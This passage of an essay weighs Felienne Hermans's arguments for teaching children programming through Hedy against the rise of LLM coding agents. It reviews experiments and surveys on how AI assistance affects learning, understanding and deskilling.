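This may well explain why some people dislike Hedy, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Some difficulty is worth keeping, and the children who found Hedy too limiting weren't defending their status. Hermans accepts this drawback. She designed Hedy for children without experience or confidence, and expects those who already love programming to learn it on their own. That is a reasonable choice for a tool that should serve a whole class.

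Hedy also leaves much of the difficulty in place. In the 2021 lessons, some pupils asked why Hedy couldn't guess that they had meant to type `print`. Gilsing and Hermans treat this as an example of the common misconception that computers are smart enough to work out what a programmer wants. An LLM can now guess this and write the rest of the program too. Hedy points out the mistake, but the pupil has to fix it. According to the manual, the main lesson of level 1 is that computers follow instructions exactly and add nothing. A pupil who stops at level 12 has never had to use Python's colons, but has still worked out what every line of the program should do.

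## Does understanding code matter more when a machine writes it?

Someone who vibe codes gets a working program without having to work out what any line of it should do. On Computer Says Maybe, Hermans says that people now tell her even more often that nobody needs to learn programming, because ChatGPT can do it. Her replies there, together with one from the VU Amsterdam interview, amount to five arguments:

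- People who can't program can't judge what the machine gives them.
- They learn nothing from receiving it.
- They come to depend on tools that may not stay free.
- Knowledge of how software works stays with a small group, so the tools don't democratise programming.
- People lose the will to make software do what they want, and the pleasure of having made it.

The argument about judging AI's output depends on AI making mistakes, so it weakens as models improve. The other arguments would apply even to a model that never made mistakes, though they have their own problems.

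### The diary app

Hermans noticed the loss of will in herself. She had used an LLM to make a small app to show her a random page of her diary every day. The diary was a PDF, and the app rejected files over 100 MB. Finding out why took her a lot of effort because the code checked the file size in two places, once in the part she saw and again behind the scenes.

She almost gave up and looked for a tool to shrink the PDF, but stopped herself and changed the app instead. For her, creating something means the technology has to "bend to my will as a creator". She worries that even students with two or three years of programming experience would have decided that 100 MB was fine.

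A current coding agent would probably remove both checks if she asked it to. But people will only ask if they realize that someone or something chose the limit and that it can be changed. Hermans wants everyone to learn this from a little programming, and they can learn it without being able to find the two checks themselves.

People can control some of what a computer does without programming. In *AI in week 41*, Hermans (2026) recommends a tool that expands abbreviations into longer text. For example, she can type "bp" to get the link to her book launch. She writes that computers can be handy as long as you have the power to shape them yourself.

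### Finding the mistakes

In the VU interview, Hermans says that ChatGPT keeps making mistakes in its answers. She advises first teaching students as many facts as possible, because people who know the facts can recognize and correct the errors.

Two teachers at TU Delft tried to convince about 500 first-year computer science students of something similar. Overklift and Zaidman (2026), in *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, describe three demonstrations in their ten-week Java course:

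- In the first lecture, they showed ChatGPT-5 giving a correct definition of prime numbers. It then classified a series of numbers and got the ninth one wrong.
- Before the mid-term exam, they showed code that ChatGPT had written to decide whether two objects are equal. It compiled without warnings, but it could decide that a person was equal to a student while the student was not equal to the person.
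- Near the end, the class marked ChatGPT's answer to an old programming exam. It looked good at first sight, but it earned only about 6.7 out of 10.

The students were surprised by some of the mistakes, and Overklift and Zaidman conclude that a vibe coding course shouldn't replace the introductory one. But they had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone learned more. The model also lost some marks over conventions that the students knew but the exam text didn't mention. The model dates from August 2025, so teachers who repeat the demonstration may have to look harder for errors each year.

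Ball has had models write 900 lines of code that compiled without errors and ran perfectly. He also argues that people call code "good" mostly when it is easy for humans to work with, and that this ease won't matter once humans stop changing the code. Meiert (2026), in *Whether AI Will Be Catastrophic for Software Development Depends on Maintenance*, is less sure, because nearly all software decays and somebody has to maintain it for years. Meiert doesn't think AI can do this well yet but expects it probably will.

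The bigger problem for Hermans's argument is that school wouldn't teach most people nearly enough to find the remaining mistakes. The Delft teachers had to point out to computer science students that a comparison works in only one direction, so a pupil who has finished Hedy won't notice it. People can check whether the diary app shows a diary page without reading code. They can't easily check whether it also sends the diary to somebody else, but a few years of school programming wouldn't help much with that either. The remaining mistakes are therefore a good reason to train experts but only a weak reason to teach everybody to program.

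### Do people learn from code they didn't write?

Shen and Tamkin ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

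The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 out of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four participants who let it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable participants may simply have asked better questions.

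Anthropic sells coding tools, so this result goes against its interests, which makes it more credible. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so this isn't a study of beginners. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it shows little about what people remember later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant, but they didn't test this.

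Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, come closer to an ordinary course. They had first-year students in Sydney do three exercises in C, either with ChatGPT or with a web search that excluded generative AI, and analysed the results of 55 students:

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
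| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT group handed in better work and remembered less about it. They didn't forget faster over the two days, so the difference arose during the exercises. But some of the ten recall questions were about details of the submitted code, and people unsurprisingly remember less of what they didn't write. The experiment doesn't show which group would do better on a new exercise.

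The participants in a 2023 trial were closer to Hermans's own pupils. According to the overview in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some of them with OpenAI's Codex. Bergh and Vassar report that the children with AI wrote better code and that their retention didn't differ significantly from the other children's, either immediately or a week later. Trials in other subjects have also produced clearly positive results. In one from the same overview, the ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam taken without AI.

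In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies covering 1,069 programming students. On average, students who had learned with AI did 0.14 standard deviations better in exams. The plausible range runs from 0.18 worse to 0.47 better, so AI may have helped, harmed or done nothing. Three of the ten studies let students use AI in the exam itself, and this made a significant difference to the results. All ten appeared between 2023 and 2025, before the current coding agents.

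Hermans goes too far when she says that people who use ChatGPT "will not learn anything". People who accept its code without thinking probably learn very little, but those who ask it to explain things can learn a good deal. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, draws a similar distinction in a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Users who let AI replace practice can submit the same code as users who practise better with its help. Yao finds patterns suggesting that contests which prohibit AI select for users who have actually acquired the skill.

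Teachers can do something similar in class. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles and Falor, 2026) describes a first programming course at Utah State University that let students use AI but required them to discuss their code in interviews. The students used AI more for their assignments but still showed adequate understanding in written exams. The comparison is with earlier years, so it can't separate the effect of the interviews from other changes, but it suggests that students can still learn to understand code in a course that allows AI.

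### Shoemakers and horse owners

Hermans connects these worries to deskilling, Harry Braverman's term for workers' loss of skill and knowledge when employers split up and mechanise their work. Her example in the VU interview is the shoemaker, who used to make a whole shoe. When assembly lines arrived, machines replaced many workers and the rest made only a small part of each shoe, so a lot of knowledge disappeared. Hermans asks whether we do this to ourselves when we hand over essays and presentations to AI, because preparing them fills our heads with things that may give us new ideas later.

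Hermans applies this to teachers as well in *Why not to use LLMs in computer science education?*, a companion to her June 2024 post. She argues that teachers learn from their students' mistakes when they grade, and stop learning when a machine does it. She adds that AI would hide overwork, because a professor who might once have gone on strike over having to grade 80 essays in a day can now get through them with an LLM.

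Ball also compares programmers to shoemakers, but for the opposite purpose. "Yes, there are still Italian shoe makers around," he writes. "But look at your feet." He is right that most people are happy with cheap, comfortable factory shoes, but that doesn't address Braverman's concern, which was with the people who make them.

But deskilling means losing a skill, and most people never knew how to program. The term fits professional programmers and teachers much better than 12-year-olds. Hermans comes closest to extending the argument to everyone else in a remark about CSS, the language that determines what a web page looks like. She isn't good at CSS, and an LLM made her app look nice. In accepting its help, she accepted that she would never learn CSS. She can live with that because she is still a programmer, but she would be sad if people felt this way about all of programming.

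People who feel this way also need the tool every time they want to make something, and Hermans points out that it is "maybe not free forever". Somebody who learns to program can stop paying, but free models that people run on their own computers would solve much of the problem, and a subscription may still be cheaper than years of lessons.

Her objection to the word "democratising" is stronger. Even if everybody can order an app, she says, the knowledge stays with a very small group, many of whom don't share her view of the world. People who order an app get a product but no say in how the tool that made it works.

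People who vibe code still get the product, and Hermans underrates this. On the podcast she complains that programming courses ignore people with a specific goal, such as making an app to track when they fed their horse. The courses ask them to print prime numbers first. With vibe coding, the horse owner can have the app in an afternoon.

AI can also widen what trained people do. In a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. The respondents are professionals describing their own progress, and their employer sells AI tools, so the survey can't show that horse owners learn anything. But it does count against the idea that AI only makes people more passive.

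### Explaining, and playing chess

In her talk at DDD Europe, Hermans doubted that LLMs meet Peter Naur's 1984 standard for intellectual work, the ability to explain and defend your reasoning. That standard gives people a reason to understand code even when it has no mistakes.

LLMs now write fluent explanations of their code, so their output can't easily settle that doubt. Naur's standard is more useful when applied to people. Even if the code is perfect, somebody has to answer for a program that decides who gets a parking permit, and they can't defend it by saying that the model wrote it. The interviews in Utah test this ability to answer for a program.

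Some programmers who rely heavily on agents agree. In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) says that AI generates the vast majority of his code and that agents aren't worse at coding than humans. He still writes some himself because he struggles to pay attention when he only reads and approves code, and he feels less ownership of the result. He sees writing code as a way of thinking about a system, which helps professionals who have to look after one, but most people don't have that responsibility.

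The argument from pleasure applies to more people. Hermans says she feels nothing about the diary app and isn't excited to use it, while the Arabic app she wrote by hand still gives her joy. She has considered rebuilding the diary app by hand, although it would be uglier. The same contrast exists between the child who programs a rainbow heart and the one who requests a picture of it.

Professional programmers report similar feelings. Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 software engineers and found that AI can unsettle their sense of craft and identity and make their work less meaningful to them. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this is. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the groups with and without AI both reported enjoying the tasks a lot.

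Hermans's most hopeful example in the talk is chess. Computers overtook the best human players decades ago, and people kept playing. Programming could survive in the same way, as something people do because they like it. But chess is an optional hobby in most schools. If programming becomes like chess, that is a reason to offer a good club, but not necessarily to require every child to study it.

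### What should courses teach instead?

Some computer science teachers want students to begin with prompts. Reeves and colleagues argued for this in "Prompts First, Finally" (2024) because, in their view, programming had always been moving away from the hardware, from switches to programming languages and eventually to ordinary language. Coding agents have since made this approach far more practical.

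Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026) are more careful. They treat an agent as a "flaky compiler". A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and programmers normally trust it completely. A flaky one sometimes gets the translation wrong, so students have to learn to specify exactly what they want and take responsibility for what they get. If agents become less flaky, checking their output will matter less, but specifying will matter just as much, especially if Ball is right that most bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing.

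This proposal is closer to Hermans's view than it looks, because she also wants students to practise making plans in ordinary language, separately from syntax. However, her students then turn their plans into code themselves.

In her 2024 post, Hermans answered the point that professionals use LLMs by saying that nobody yet knew how they used them, or whether they would still work that way when current students graduated. That was a good argument, because a course built around the autocomplete of 2024 would have been out of date by the time its first students finished. But it also supports revising courses often, and it gets weaker once professionals settle on a way of working.

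She also accuses her colleagues of inconsistency. Professionals use GitHub, debugging tools and code reviews too, yet many courses don't teach them, and computer scientists keep promoting LaTeX, a typesetting system that industry hardly uses. She suspects they want LLMs in the classroom because they think LLMs are cool. That may be true of some, but the obvious remedy for the inconsistency is to teach code review as well.

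Her best point, made in 2024, is that students with more prior knowledge were already getting the most help from LLMs. Bergh and Vassar describe the same pattern in earlier research, where stronger students questioned the suggestions and struggling students accepted them and became dependent. This supports teaching some programming before giving students an agent, but it doesn't show how much, and the right amount may shrink as the tools get better at teaching.

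Hermans has moved from trying LLMs to refusing them. On the podcast, apparently in mid-2025, she still called the CSS for her diary app useful. In March 2026 she told de Jong (2026), in *Technology influences us, while we think we think ourselves*, "I don't use it myself", and said that dealing with a technology can also mean not using it. Beyond programming, her 2024 post criticises the climate impact of LLMs, the exploitation of the workers behind them and the bias in their output.

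In the same interview, she says she asks students for essays because she wants to know what they think, and wants them to find out that they can do something they thought they couldn't. She doesn't expect good essays, which she can read in *The New Yorker*. The same reasons are her best argument for having a child write a program that an agent could write in seconds, and they would hold however good the agent became. But because she refuses to use the tools, her claim that they make many mistakes describes an experience from 2025, and her readers will increasingly have a different one.
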